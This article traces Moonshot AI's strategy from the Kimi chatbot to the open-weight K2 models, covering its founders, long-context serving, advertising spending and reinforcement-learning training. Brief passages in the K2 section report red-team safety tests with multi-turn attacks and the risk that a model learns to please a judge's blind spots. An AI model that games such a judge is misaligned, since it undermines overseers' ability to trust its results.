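# Moonshot AI's leadership strategy from the Kimi chatbot to the open-weight Kimi K2

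## Moonshot's founders and the bet on long context

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that builds large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Yang Zhilin founded it in March 2023 with Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, whom he knew from Tsinghua University. Its main product is Kimi, a chatbot named after Yang's English nickname. The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after the Pink Floyd album. Its leaders have made four big bets: that a model able to read very long texts would stand out, that advertising could attract a lasting audience, that a training method called reinforcement learning would produce models that reason and act, and that giving away the finished models would benefit the company. The bet on long texts came first and grew out of Yang's research.

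Yang comes from Shantou in southern China. He entered Tsinghua in 2011 and finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, with internships at Google Brain and Meta along the way. ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* highlights two of his much-cited first-author papers. Transformer-XL let a transformer, the standard design for language models, use text from further back. It kept intermediate results from one stretch of text and reused them when processing the next. XLNet trained a model to predict the words of a passage in shuffled orders, so that it learned from the context on both sides of a word.

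Zhou played guitar in Yang's student rock band, according to Caixin Global's *The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026), which also lists the chief technology officer, Zhang Yutao, as a co-founder. Zhang and Yang had earlier built Recurrent AI, a company that sold AI tools for sales teams. Their departure led to a dispute with investors, five of whom filed for arbitration in Hong Kong, alleging that the two began raising money for Moonshot before they had the necessary waivers. Caixin Global reported that talks over equity were still going on in September 2026.

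Moonshot raised money quickly. In a February 2024 interview with the journalist Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News, Yang said that one night in the United States, around the start of 2023, he worked out that he needed at least 100 million dollars within a few months. He thought he had only one month, February, to raise it. The interview appears in English in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*, along with one that the publication Overseas Unicorn conducted the same month. Moonshot raised nearly 2 billion yuan, roughly 280 million dollars, in two rounds in 2023. In February 2024 the e-commerce and cloud group Alibaba led a round of more than 1 billion dollars that valued the 80-person company at about 2.5 billion dollars.

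Alibaba put in about $800 million for some 36% of the company. An industry investor, speaking under a pseudonym, told Zhou Wenmeng of Sina Technology in March 2024 that $600 million of this was held in a jointly managed account and had to be spent on Alibaba Cloud services. The claim rests on his word alone. If he was right, much of the largest investment was in effect computing capacity.

### Tokens, windows and weights

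A language model writes one token at a time, predicting each from the text so far. A token may be a word, part of a word, or one or two Chinese characters. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. *Kimi爆火,中国大模型何时商业落地*, a Global Times article by Chen, Yang and Ma, illustrates how earlier text narrows the prediction. Dozens of continuations are possible after the single character for "time", but only one is likely after a phrase about a paper that started in Beijing in January 1993 and whose name begins "Global Ti-".

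A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that hold what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download under a licence. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model tries answers or actions, and training adjusts its weights to favour those that earn a reward. A longer context window lets the model work with more information at once but adds nothing to its weights. Yang built his strategy on that difference.

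### Why Yang started with length

Yang dated the decision to February or March 2023, as soon as the company existed. He thought of large models as a new kind of computer and context as its memory, and ordinary computers' memory had grown by several orders of magnitude over a few decades. He saw similar growth in the history of his field. By his count, word2vec, a method from 2013, used about 5 words of context, recurrent networks about 20, their successors dozens, transformers several thousand, and the models of early 2024 several hundred thousand. He told Overseas Unicorn that with a context of a billion, today's problems would "cease to be problems".

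The commercial argument for long context was personalization. Companies usually adapt a model to a customer by fine-tuning, a round of extra training that changes the weights. Yang expected fine-tuning to die out. Instead, the context window would hold a user's whole history with the assistant, and the model would follow it. He added that nobody could replicate such a history, which was the closest he came to naming a defence against competitors. He also wanted to be early. He thought that a start-up that copies whatever OpenAI did last stays a follower, and that OpenAI did not do long context especially well.

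The historical argument does not show that longer context caused the improvements, because each generation on Yang's list also had more data and computing power than the one before. A long window is also of little use if the model loses track of what is in it. AI Technology Review's *The Rise of Moonshot from the Perspective of China's LLMs* describes how models usually fail, attending to the beginning and end of a long text and neglecting the middle. Yang knew about this problem and made "lossless" long context his slogan. In an interview he gave while raising money, he told Zhang Xiaojun that a window of millions or billions of tokens means little unless the model reasons faithfully over it.

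Long context was the first of three milestones he set toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The second was a "world model", a single architecture that handles text, images and video together, and the third was AI that keeps improving without new data from humans. He expected the last two to take two to three years.

### Kimi's launch and the two-million-character version

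Moonshot began a closed test of Kimi in October 2023 and opened it to the public on 16 November. Kimi accepted about 200,000 Chinese characters, or some 128,000 tokens, in one conversation. On 18 March 2024 the company announced a version that took 2 million characters. The engineering vice-president, Xu Xinran, spoke of analysing complete code repositories and of agents, models that carry out a task over many steps, according to the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba-backed Moonshot AI claims breakthrough in expanded Chinese-character prompt for Kimi chatbot*. Many users arrived, and on 21 March the service went down. The problems lasted two days, and Moonshot apologised.

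Hardly any of those users can have had the 2-million-character version. TMTPost described it as being in beta testing when it was announced, and China Daily (2024) still did so on 22 March. When Zhou gave the public Kimi two popular books to summarise that month, it read 52% of Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* and 66% of Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*, while the assistants from Alibaba and the software company 360 each read all of both. Those shares match a 200,000-character limit if the books have about 385,000 and 300,000 characters, so Zhou was probably testing the old Kimi. His test measured only how much of a file each product took in. A program can process a whole book by splitting it up and retrieving the passages that seem relevant, without the model ever having the entire text in its window.

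Outsiders learned very little about the method and must mostly take Moonshot's claims about the model on trust. Moonshot called the context lossless, and Pandaily's *Moonshot AI's Kimi Supports 2 Million Characters Input* reports Xu's statement that infrastructure work had made responses faster. TMTPost's account of the announcement includes no architecture or accuracy score. Four months later, Moonshot's engineers published a detailed paper on their serving system for long context, but they ran the tests on a stand-in model to protect proprietary information.

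### What length costs, and how Mooncake cuts the bill

A transformer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token it reads. In a step called attention, it compares each token with the keys of all earlier tokens to determine which of them matter, then draws on their values. The model keeps the keys and values in a store called the KVCache because it will use them again for every token it writes later.

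If 200,000 characters make 128,000 tokens, then 2 million characters make about 1.28 million tokens, and the store is ten times as large. The number of comparisons grows much faster, because a text of *n* tokens needs about *n*²/2 of them. That is 8.2 billion for the shorter text and 820 billion for the longer one, a hundred times as many, and the model repeats the comparisons in each layer. Other parts of the computation grow only in proportion to length, so the total computation grows by between ten and a hundred times.

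Memory is just as much of a problem. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, needs roughly 320 kilobytes of keys and values per token at the usual precision, or 42 gigabytes for the 200,000 characters and about 420 gigabytes for the 2 million. A server with eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors has 640 gigabytes, and the weights take up 140 of them. A single user's 2-million-character document would therefore take up most of the server's memory. Kimi's figures may well differ, since Moonshot did not publish its design.

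Moonshot responded by building a serving system, Mooncake, with Tsinghua University. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system uses separate groups of machines to read the input and write the answer, because reading needs raw computation and writing needs memory. The system also moves the stored keys and values from the graphics processors' scarce memory to the ordinary memory and disks of the same servers, which have room to keep them after a conversation pauses.

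Mooncake reduces computation by reusing work from earlier requests. It cuts each input into blocks of 512 tokens and gives each block a fingerprint based on its contents and everything before it. When a new request arrives, the scheduler looks for a machine that already holds the longest matching run of blocks. That machine loads those blocks, computes only the remainder, and streams the result to a machine that writes the answer. Qin and colleagues give two sample requests, of 6,955 and 6,472 tokens, that share their first twelve blocks. Those blocks hold 6,144 tokens, so the second request needs fresh computation for only about 5% of its input. Such overlap occurs when someone uploads a contract and asks several questions about it. The subtitle of the conference version, *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025), describes the approach as trading more storage for less computation.

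In a sample of 23,608 real requests from one hour, about half of the stored blocks could be reused. Qin and colleagues replayed real traffic on a stand-in model with the design of Llama 2 70B and found that Mooncake could handle 75% more requests than the baseline system. A later version of *Mooncake* gives a range of gains for such traffic, starting at 59%. These are large gains for a company short of processors. But the first reading of a new document still requires the full computation. Mooncake can spread that reading over several machines, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. The system refused requests when it was full, and *Mooncake* devotes a whole section to predicting overload so that the system can refuse a request before wasting computation on it.

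The average input in the same sample was 8,590 tokens, about 7% of the 128,000-token window Kimi already offered in 2023. That is long for a chatbot message, and an average can hide a few enormous documents, but most requests evidently did not need a window that size, let alone one ten times larger.

### Rivals catch up within days

Alibaba, which had led Moonshot's funding round a month earlier, let everyone process documents of up to 10 million characters for free within days of Moonshot's announcement. A few hours later, 360 announced a closed test with 5 million characters, and Zhou reported that the search company Baidu was planning 2 to 5 million.

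"Li Liang", the pseudonymous investor in Zhou's report, argued that long text was nothing special technically and that others had stayed out because it used so much computing power. Summarising one novel might cost 5 to 10 yuan, and Moonshot could not charge for it while big companies gave the same thing away. Li had money in a Chinese model start-up, possibly a competitor, so his view calls for some caution. He also did not address quality, which was Yang's whole point. But he seems to have been right about price. A rival could hurt Moonshot with a model that was no better, as long as it satisfied most readers and a parent company was willing to pay for it.

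Yang's own theory also gave Moonshot no reason to expect a lasting lead in context length. He expected context windows to grow exponentially, by a sort of Moore's law, which would soon make any given length ordinary. By July 2024, Qin and colleagues were reporting that the windows of recent models had grown from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 and even a million. Moonshot also shared the system that made its serving cheaper, releasing Mooncake's code in November 2024. *Mooncake Disaggregated Architecture for LLM Inference*, a set of slides for the Internet Engineering Task Force, lists Alibaba among the adopters. The personal history that Yang had talked about might have held users, but building it up required them to stay with Kimi for years.

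Moonshot's later models did not keep the 2-million figure. The conversions below use the first Kimi's ratio and are rough, because models split text into tokens differently.

| Date | Product | Window in tokens | In Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Kimi | about 128,000 | 200,000 |
| March 2024 | Kimi, beta test | about 1.28 million | 2 million |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 128,000 | about 200,000 |
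| September 2025 | K2 update | 256,000 | about 400,000 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 million | about 1.6 million |

K2, the model that made Moonshot known abroad, thus had a context window no longer than the 2023 chatbot's. Cost is the most likely reason. In October 2025 Moonshot released Kimi Linear, a smaller model whose form of attention needs less memory on long inputs, and K3 later introduced the million-token window. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) lists software engineering and in-depth research among the tasks K3 is meant for. These tasks fill the window with code and search results, much as Xu had imagined in March 2024, when most people used Kimi to summarise novels and papers.

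## Paying for users in 2024, and stopping after DeepSeek's rise

The 2-million-character announcement gave Kimi a burst of free publicity. Visits to its website and app quadrupled to 12.6 million in March 2024, putting Kimi just behind Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to data from the tracking site AIcpb reported by TechNode (2024). But bigger companies soon offered longer context windows for free, and Moonshot spent heavily on advertising for the rest of the year to keep Kimi growing.

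### The economics of a free chatbot

In paid growth, a company pays a platform to show an advertisement. Some viewers install the app, and some of them still use it weeks later. The acquisition cost is the advertising bill divided by the number of new users. Revenue from the users who stay has to cover the cost of acquiring everyone, including those who left, plus the cost of serving users.

Fu's *Subsidies Can't Buy Loyalty* compares Kimi's campaign with earlier battles on the Chinese internet. Meituan in food delivery and Didi in ride-hailing handed out coupons until they had beaten their rivals, then stopped. That strategy suits a chatbot poorly. More drivers on a ride-hailing app mean shorter waits for every passenger, but Kimi's answers hardly improve when more people use it, and switching to another free chatbot takes a minute. Every question also uses computing power, so free users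 cost Moonshot more the more they use Kimi.

Fu saw two returns besides fees: users' questions supplied fresh training data, and rising traffic impressed investors, whose money could then pay for more advertising. Moonshot did raise more than $300 million in August 2024 from investors including Tencent, which owns WeChat. Reports of the valuation range from $3 billion to $3.3 billion. The value of the data is harder to judge because Fu does not measure how much it improved the models.

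Moonshot earned little from user fees. In May 2024 it began testing "tips", payments that gave users priority at busy times. Sun (2024), in *Humans Finds AI Not Trustworthy*, lists six options: 5.2 yuan for 4 days, 9.99 for 8, 28.8 for 23, 49.9 for 40, 99 for 93 and 399 for a full year, or about 1.1 to 1.3 yuan a day. Users had reason to pay for priority only because Kimi was crowded, as the March outage had shown.

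If advertising brought in each new user for 12.5 yuan, one in 32 would have to buy the 399-yuan tip to repay it, before Moonshot paid for any computing. At 30 yuan a user, one in 13 would have to. Yang did not think subscriptions were the final answer. He told an audience that May that subscription revenue grows with the number of users, not with the value the product creates. He said he hoped AI companies would eventually take a share of the extra economic output they made possible, but Kimi had no way to collect one in 2024.

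### What the advertising cost

Moonshot did not publish its advertising budget, so every figure is an outside estimate. The marketing analytics firm AppGrowing estimated that Chinese AI companies spent more than 500 million yuan on ads in the third quarter of 2024, including 150 million by Moonshot and 200 million by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok (Jiang, *Chinese AI firms are splurging on ads*). AppGrowing estimates a platform's revenue from public accounts and measures such as daily users, the number of ads shown and the price of a thousand views, then uses that revenue to estimate what each advertiser paid. It offers the results "for reference" only.

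Zhang (2025), in *Moonshot AI Halts Advertising Campaigns Amid DeepSeek Craze*, puts Kimi's spending in October 2024 at 199 million yuan, the sixteenth-largest total in China's app market, without naming who made the estimate. The article describes this as a tenth of what the shopping app Pinduoduo spent, but by its own figures it was about a sixth. AppGrowing's total for the third quarter averages only 50 million yuan a month. Either Moonshot quadrupled its spending in October or the two estimates measure different things, so their sum would have no clear meaning.

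Estimates of the acquisition cost per user are also hard to compare. Fu cites investors who put the average at 12 to 13 yuan, with total spending of at least 200,000 yuan a day, and later press reports of 30 yuan or more on Bilibili, a video site popular with students and young professionals. Fu dates the lower figure to the beginning of 2023 but probably meant early 2024, since Kimi did not exist at the earlier date. The figures do not prove that the cost more than doubled, because the first is an average and the second is the cost of a registered user on a single platform. A rise is still plausible, since several chatbot companies were bidding for the same audience.

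199 million yuan would buy about 16 million users at 12.5 yuan each, but only 6.6 million at 30 yuan each.

*Kimi Garners 36 Million MAUs* (Sun, 2024) reports that Kimi had more than 36 million monthly active users (MAU) in October 2024. MAU is the number of different people who use a product in a month, so it includes anyone who installed Kimi that month, asked one question and never came back. If the spending estimate and this count are both right, between 18% and 44% of those users had just arrived through an advertisement.

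Retention therefore mattered more than the headline number. If acquiring a user costs 30 yuan and one in three stays, each retained user costs 90 yuan. Fu cites 24.05 million visits by 3.99 million people in July 2024, or about six visits each, too few to suggest a strong habit. By November, Yang had reached a similar view, calling retention crucial and linking it to progress towards artificial general intelligence.

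### Competing with Doubao

ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, was Kimi's main competitor for these users. Peng, in *China's AI App Monthly Active Users Hit 100 Million in November*, cites figures from the research firm QuestMobile for June to November 2024. Kimi grew from 4.6 million monthly active users to around 22 million, which made it second in China. Doubao grew from 27.5 million to 56 million. Kimi grew much faster in percentage terms, but Doubao added 28.5 million users and Kimi about 17 million.

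QuestMobile's figure of 22 million is also well below the 36 million Moonshot claimed for the previous month. Moonshot may have included people who used Kimi on the web, while QuestMobile counted app users. Either way, the larger figure can't be used to compare Kimi with Doubao.

ByteDance could advertise Doubao on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which it owns. QuestMobile's research director, Chen Yan, told Yicai that more than 700 million people used TikTok each month and that they were more likely than others to start using Doubao. Industry insiders cited by Fu said that Douyin for a time nearly barred advertisements for all other chatbots. Moonshot had advertised mainly on Bilibili, where one video maker said Pinduoduo was the only client that had ever seemed richer to him. ByteDance then promoted Doubao on Bilibili too, by buying the search keyword "Kimi".

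When ByteDance promotes Doubao on its own platform, Douyin, it gives up the fee another advertiser would have paid, whereas Moonshot had to pay cash to other companies' platforms. ByteDance could also spend cash. Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom* reports that it spent 124 million yuan on Doubao advertisements in the first ten days of June 2024. That figure is hard to reconcile with AppGrowing's 200 million for the entire following quarter, unless June was a short burst, which is another reason to treat all these totals as rough.

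### The Recurrent AI arbitration

Five investors and Recurrent AI itself filed for arbitration in November 2024 over waivers that Yang and Zhang Yutao allegedly lacked. The founders' lawyer, David Morrison, replied that the case had no basis in law or fact, according to Pandaily's *Moonshot AI Responds to Founder Yang Zhilin Being Taken to Arbitration*.

In December a partner at GSR Ventures, one of the five, said he was willing to drop the claims against the founders. He instead accused Zhang Yutong, a former colleague who is now Moonshot's president, of concealing shares she held in the company. Yang answered that the shares were compensation for her long-term contributions as a co-founder, TechNode (2024) reported.

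Yang offered to give up some of his shares, but the investors wanted more, and by late February 2025 the case had gone to a tribunal, according to TechNode (2025). The case was still open in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026), a Reuters report, describes settlement talks ahead of a planned Hong Kong stock market listing. Recurrent received 9.5% of Moonshot's original shares when the company started. Recurrent and its investors now want compensation equal to 10.5% of those shares, which one person told Reuters could be worth more than $700 million.

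### DeepSeek and the advertising halt

In January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering and costs much less to run than OpenAI's comparable model, o1. DeepSeek's chatbot reached 35 million daily users within a few weeks without paid promotion, according to Pandaily's *Under DeepSeek’s Impact, Moonshot AI Significantly Reduces Marketing Budget*. Moonshot had claimed about that many monthly users after spending on promotion for more than a year. It had released its own reasoning model, k1.5, on the same day as R1, but k1.5 received far less attention.

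News that Moonshot was cutting its advertising came out on 18 February, the date of TMTPost's *Moonshot AI Slashes Marketing Budget Amid DeepSeek Competition* (2025). The company suspended advertising on several Android channels and stopped working with outside advertising platforms. Some reports called this a halt and others a large reduction.

People familiar with the decision to cut spending told TMTPost that excitement over DeepSeek had made the public curious about AI products in general, so Kimi was gaining users on its own and had less need to buy them. Pandaily, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, reported that Moonshot internally attributed the cut to "external factors and internal strategic changes". A source told Pandaily that the team had reviewed DeepSeek's success and concluded that it should focus on having the best underlying models.

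Both explanations can be true, but the second explains more. If people are already looking for chatbots, some advertising is wasted on those who would have come anyway, which is a good reason to pause for a month or two. It is a weaker reason to fall behind competitors, and Zhang's article still cited October's figure of 36 million monthly users. The change of strategy had also begun before R1, when Yang made retention the priority and narrowed the business in November. Other companies were cutting back too. Zhang wrote that all but one of the six leading Chinese model start-ups had recently reduced or paused their advertising.

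Lack of money was probably not why Moonshot stopped paying for users. Pandaily estimated its cash at close to 10 billion yuan, though that looks like the 11 billion it had raised minus some computing vouchers from Alibaba, without subtracting two years of spending. The true figure must have been lower, but Moonshot could still have paid for many more months at October's rate. A full year at that rate would have cost about 2.4 billion yuan, more than a fifth of what it had raised, and Moonshot could spend that money on researchers and processors instead.

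### From third place to seventh

Kimi fell from third in China by monthly active users in August 2024 to seventh in June 2025, according to AIcpb figures reported by Reuters in *Moonshot AI Joins Big Chinese Open Source Wave* (Mo and Goh, 2025). Mo and Goh linked the decline to DeepSeek's low-cost models. The advertising halt, which came between the two dates, is another likely cause.

Stopping the advertisements must have done some damage. If a fifth or more of October's users had only just arrived through an advertisement, stopping would remove them from the monthly count almost at once, even if every regular user stayed. Downloads should fall first, since advertising affects them most directly. *AI apps battle for China's mobile mindshare* (2025), a China Innovation Watch article on app downloads in March 2025, refers to Kimi's "collapse".

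Meanwhile, rivals were spending more. Tencent advertised its own assistant, Yuanbao, on nearly all its products. By late February, Yuanbao had passed both Kimi and Doubao in downloads, Lv reported in *Tencent Boosts Paid Ads for AI Assistant App*. Alibaba was promoting another assistant, Quark. Both companies owned shares in Moonshot and were now competing with it for users.

Kimi's ranking also depended on how its rivals were doing. DeepSeek, Yuanbao and Quark were all rising, and if all three started below Kimi, they could account for three of the four places it lost, even if no one stopped using it. The halt in advertising probably made the fall faster and deeper. But even with more advertising, Kimi would have had to compete with a free rival that had a more celebrated model, and with three companies that could promote chatbots inside apps they already owned. At 30 yuan a user, October's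 budget paid for 6.6 million users a month, and many of them would have left.

DeepSeek had become popular without advertising, but it too was losing users by August 2025, when Doubao had 157 million monthly users, according to Chow's *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China’s most popular AI app*. TechNode (2026) reported that by May 2026 Doubao had 382 million users, Alibaba's Qwen 167 million and DeepSeek 130 million, and that QuestMobile placed only these three in the top tier. In June 2026 alone, Doubao gained another 13.78 million users, more than half of Kimi's total at the end of its advertising campaign.

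## How Kimi k1.5, K2 and K2 Thinking were trained

Moonshot changed its research direction before it cut its advertising. On 16 November 2024, a year after Kimi opened to the public, Yang presented k0-math, a model for solving mathematics problems, and told reporters that the company's focus would shift to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek released R1 two months later, and news of the advertising cut came a month after that. In KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*, Yang says he decided between February and April 2024 to make Kimi the only product. Moonshot stopped updating two overseas apps, Ohai and Noisee, that September, according to Pandaily's *Moonshot AI’s Yang Zhilin Claims to Have Taken the Initiative*. Yang wanted fewer products so that he could keep the team small, but Kimi was still advertising heavily in October.

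Yang favored reinforcement learning mostly because good text was running out, a problem he told reporters more computing power could not fix. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training material, and the hard part is telling good attempts from bad ones. He also thought the method suited a small company, because pre-training budgets might grow from $1 billion to $10 billion and then $100 billion, while reinforcement learning started from a much lower base and good ideas would make a difference there for some time. He still expected pre-training to improve models for another half to full generation.

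Yang called reasoning the second step in his plans, after long context. Nine months earlier, he had put the "world model" second and AI that improves without new human data third, so he had in effect moved the third step forward.

k0-math was a modest start. In Moonshot's own tests it beat OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on Chinese exams from junior high school to postgraduate level. On two harder sets of competition problems, OMNI-MATH and AIME, it reached 90% and 83% of o1-mini's best scores, and it sometimes took absurdly long routes through easy problems. A model that reasons about images, k1, followed in December, and k1.5 in January was the third upgrade in three months, as LongPort noted.

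### Rewarding k1.5 for the right answer

*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a training method with few parts. The model first learns from examples of long chains of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes before its final answer. It then attempts each problem several times. Each attempt scores 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the reasoning.

Training compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. It adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

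(*r* − *r̄* − *τ* log(*p*_new / *p*_old))²

Here *r* is the attempt's reward, *r̄* is the average reward, and the *p*'s are the probabilities that the new and old versions of the model would write that attempt. Suppose one attempt in four is correct. The average reward is then 0.25, so the correct attempt is 0.75 above it and the wrong ones are 0.25 below. If *τ* is 1, the expression reaches zero when the correct attempt has become about 2.1 times as likely as before, or a wrong one about 0.78 times as likely. A larger *τ* makes these changes smaller and keeps training stable.

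Many reinforcement learning systems also have a value function, a second network that estimates partway through an attempt how well it will end. Kimi Team trained k1.5 without one, partly to save computation and partly so that the model would learn to recover from errors. Suppose the model makes an error, finds it a page later, goes back and solves the problem. A good value function would lower its estimate as soon as the error appeared, and the model would learn to avoid such detours. When only the final answer counts, the whole attempt earns a reward of 1, including the error and its correction. But bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer also earns 1, so Kimi Team excluded multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, whose answers a model can easily guess.

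The team didn't use tree search, for a related reason. Tree search tries several next steps, scores them, and returns to an earlier branch when one fails. A model with a long enough context window can do much the same in a single text, because it can refer back to its failed attempts. k1.5 trained with a window of 128,000 tokens, and its performance kept improving as its answers grew longer. Kimi's users rarely filled a window of that size with documents, but the model could fill it with its own working, which gave Moonshot's first bet, on long context, a new use.

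Long answers slow training down. Processors work on many attempts at once, and one attempt that runs to 100,000 tokens delays all the others. Moonshot addressed this with partial rollouts, which limit how many tokens each attempt can generate per round. The system saves an unfinished attempt and continues it in the next round. With a limit of 25,000 tokens, for example, the 100,000-token attempt would take four rounds, and short attempts would finish in the meantime.

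The answers also became expensive to serve, so the team added a reward for brevity. For each correct answer it is

0.5 − (length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

where the shortest and longest are among the attempts at the same problem. Three correct answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens therefore get 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A wrong answer can lose points for being long but can't gain any for being short; otherwise the model could profit from giving up early. Training adds a weighted version of this number to the reward for correctness. Since the comparison is only between answers to the same problem, hard problems can still get long answers. Kimi Team turned the brevity reward on late because it slowed learning at the beginning. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* reports that a second round of training for shorter answers cut their length by about 20% on AIME 2024, a set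 of American competition problems, and by about 10% on MATH-500.

k1.5 scored 77.5 on AIME 2024 and 96.2 on MATH-500, which put it level with OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest reasoning models.

DeepSeek had arrived at much the same method for R1, which rewarded final results and used neither a value function nor tree search. DeepSeek had first tried reinforcement learning with no worked examples, found that the model mixed languages, and added a small number of examples for R1 itself. According to slides by ZOMI, the main differences were that k1.5 could also handle images and that R1's weights, unlike k1.5's, were open. The training method therefore does little to explain why R1 got so much more attention.

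### K2's experts and attention heads

Moonshot built Kimi K2, released in July 2025, for agents. It has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion for each token because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 384 small networks, called experts, and a router picks 8 of them for each token. One further expert handles every token. All the weights have to be in memory, but the computation is closer to that of a model with 32 billion weights.

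In *Kimi K2*, Kimi Team (2025) credits DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, as the starting point. K2 has the same number of layers (61) and active experts, and it uses the same multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens. It differs mostly in its proportions.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
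| Weights used per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Experts | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |

Moonshot added experts because small-scale experiments showed that a larger pool improved the model even when the number of active experts stayed the same. To reach a given accuracy, a model with 8 experts for each active one needed 1.69 times as much computation as a model with 48, the ratio used in K2. A model with 32 needed only 1.15 times as much, so the gains were already shrinking.

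The cut in attention heads matters most for agents, which fill the context window with search results and code. Each head compares tokens separately, so every extra head adds to computation that already grows steeply with length. Kimi Team calculated that K2 would need 83% more computation at a length of 128,000 tokens if it had 128 heads instead of 64. This implies that the existing 64 heads account for roughly 83% of the computation at that length. In experiments, doubling the heads reduced prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%.

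Moonshot pre-trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, nearly all in short sequences of 4,096 tokens. Near the end, it trained the model on 60 billion tokens, 0.4% of the total, in sequences of about 32,000. The team then used YaRN, a known technique, to extend the context window to 128,000 tokens.

To get more out of scarce data, Moonshot had a language model rewrite good texts in different styles. In one test, a model trained on ten passes over original encyclopedia text scored 23.8% on a quiz of short factual questions, while one trained on a single pass over ten rewritten versions scored 28.9%. But Moonshot rewrote its large collections at most twice, and it named factual errors in rewritten text as an open problem.

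### Keeping a trillion-weight model stable

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's prediction errors into changes to its weights. Moonshot used Muon because models learned more from the same number of tokens with it than with AdamW, the usual choice. But at large scale, Muon produced very large attention logits, the scores an attention head gives to pairs of tokens by multiplying a query from one token by a key from the other. In a test model with 53 billion weights, some logits quickly passed 1,000. Scores that large can make training unstable or ruin it.

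The existing remedies did not fit. One caps the scores but lets the queries and keys behind them keep growing, and another needs the full keys, which latent attention does not keep. Moonshot's answer, MuonClip, adds a correction after every Muon update:

1. Muon changes the weights as usual.
2. For each attention head, the system looks up the largest logit in the latest batch of text.
3. If the logit is 100 or less, the head's weights stay as they are.
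4. If it is higher, the system divides 100 by it and shrinks the head's query and key weights accordingly.

Suppose a head's largest logit is 400 and the limit is 100. To bring the logit down to the limit, the system has to multiply it by 0.25. Since the logit is a product of a query and a key, the system multiplies the main weights for each by 0.5, the square root of 0.25. A separate part of the query and key records the positions of tokens, and all heads share the positional part of the key. Shrinking that shared part would affect heads whose logits were within the limit, so the system leaves it unchanged and multiplies the positional query weights by the full 0.25.

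During K2's training, the largest logits rose to 100 and stayed there until about 30% of the way through the run, when they fell on their own. The model's error never spiked over the 15.5 trillion training tokens. A failed run at this size would have been a serious loss for a company with Moonshot's resources, so the correction was valuable even though it didn't directly improve K2's abilities.

### Practice with simulated tools

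The internet has few records of agents working through tasks with unfamiliar tools, so Moonshot generated its own. It collected more than 3,000 real tool descriptions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and generated over 20,000 more for fields such as financial trading and robot control. It created thousands of agents with different sets of tools and gave each one tasks with written criteria for success. Language models played the users, a simulator returned the tools' results, including some failures, and another model judged each attempt. Moonshot then trained K2 on the successful attempts.

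K2 could learn to use simulated tools that behave differently from real ones, or to satisfy a judge with the same blind spots. Kimi Team acknowledged the first problem and used real environments for programming, where a task counts as solved if the code passes its tests. The system could run more than 10,000 of these environments at once.

Moonshot then trained K2 with reinforcement learning, using k1.5's formula. Many tasks had answers that a program could check. For writing and other open-ended tasks, K2 compared pairs of its own answers against lists of criteria, and its choices became the reward. A model that grades itself can drift toward the kind of writing it already tends to produce, so the team kept retraining K2 as a judge on tasks with checkable answers. They hoped that better judgement of mathematics and code would carry over to essays. K2 won 85% of its comparisons on one creative-writing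 test, against 68.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of self-grading.

k1.5's brevity reward gave way to a simpler rule: each type of task had a token limit, and the system cut off and penalised any answer that exceeded it.

For safety training, Moonshot used one model to write deceptive requests and another to judge K2's replies. K2 passed every direct test involving criminal requests, but only 56% to 58% of tests in which an attacker repeatedly refined a request or led up to it over several turns. DeepSeek-V3 passed 21% and 32% of tests under the same two attacks.

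K2's main results were 65.8 in a single attempt on SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real faults in software, and 66.1 on Tau2-Bench, which simulates customer service with tools. DeepSeek-V3 scored 38.8 on SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic reported 72.7 for Claude Sonnet 4. All the models in the comparison ran in non-thinking mode, without a long chain of thought before the answer, so K2 was not compared with reasoning models at full strength. K2 was weak on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, where it scored 4.7.

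### K2 Thinking and its 300 steps

K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, combined the two lines of work. It has the same architecture and number of weights as K2, but it reasons between tool calls: it can think, search, read a page, think again and write code to check a result. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model can make 200 to 300 calls in a row without human help. Moonshot said earlier models deteriorated after 30 to 50 steps.

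This ability depends on high limits for steps and tokens. In the web search tests, K2 Thinking could take up to 300 steps and use up to 24,000 reasoning tokens per step, or 7.2 million in all, about 28 times the size of its context window. When the window overflowed, the system hid the results of all earlier tool calls. The ordinary chat on Kimi's website offered fewer tools and steps, and Moonshot AI warned that the chat might not reproduce the published scores.

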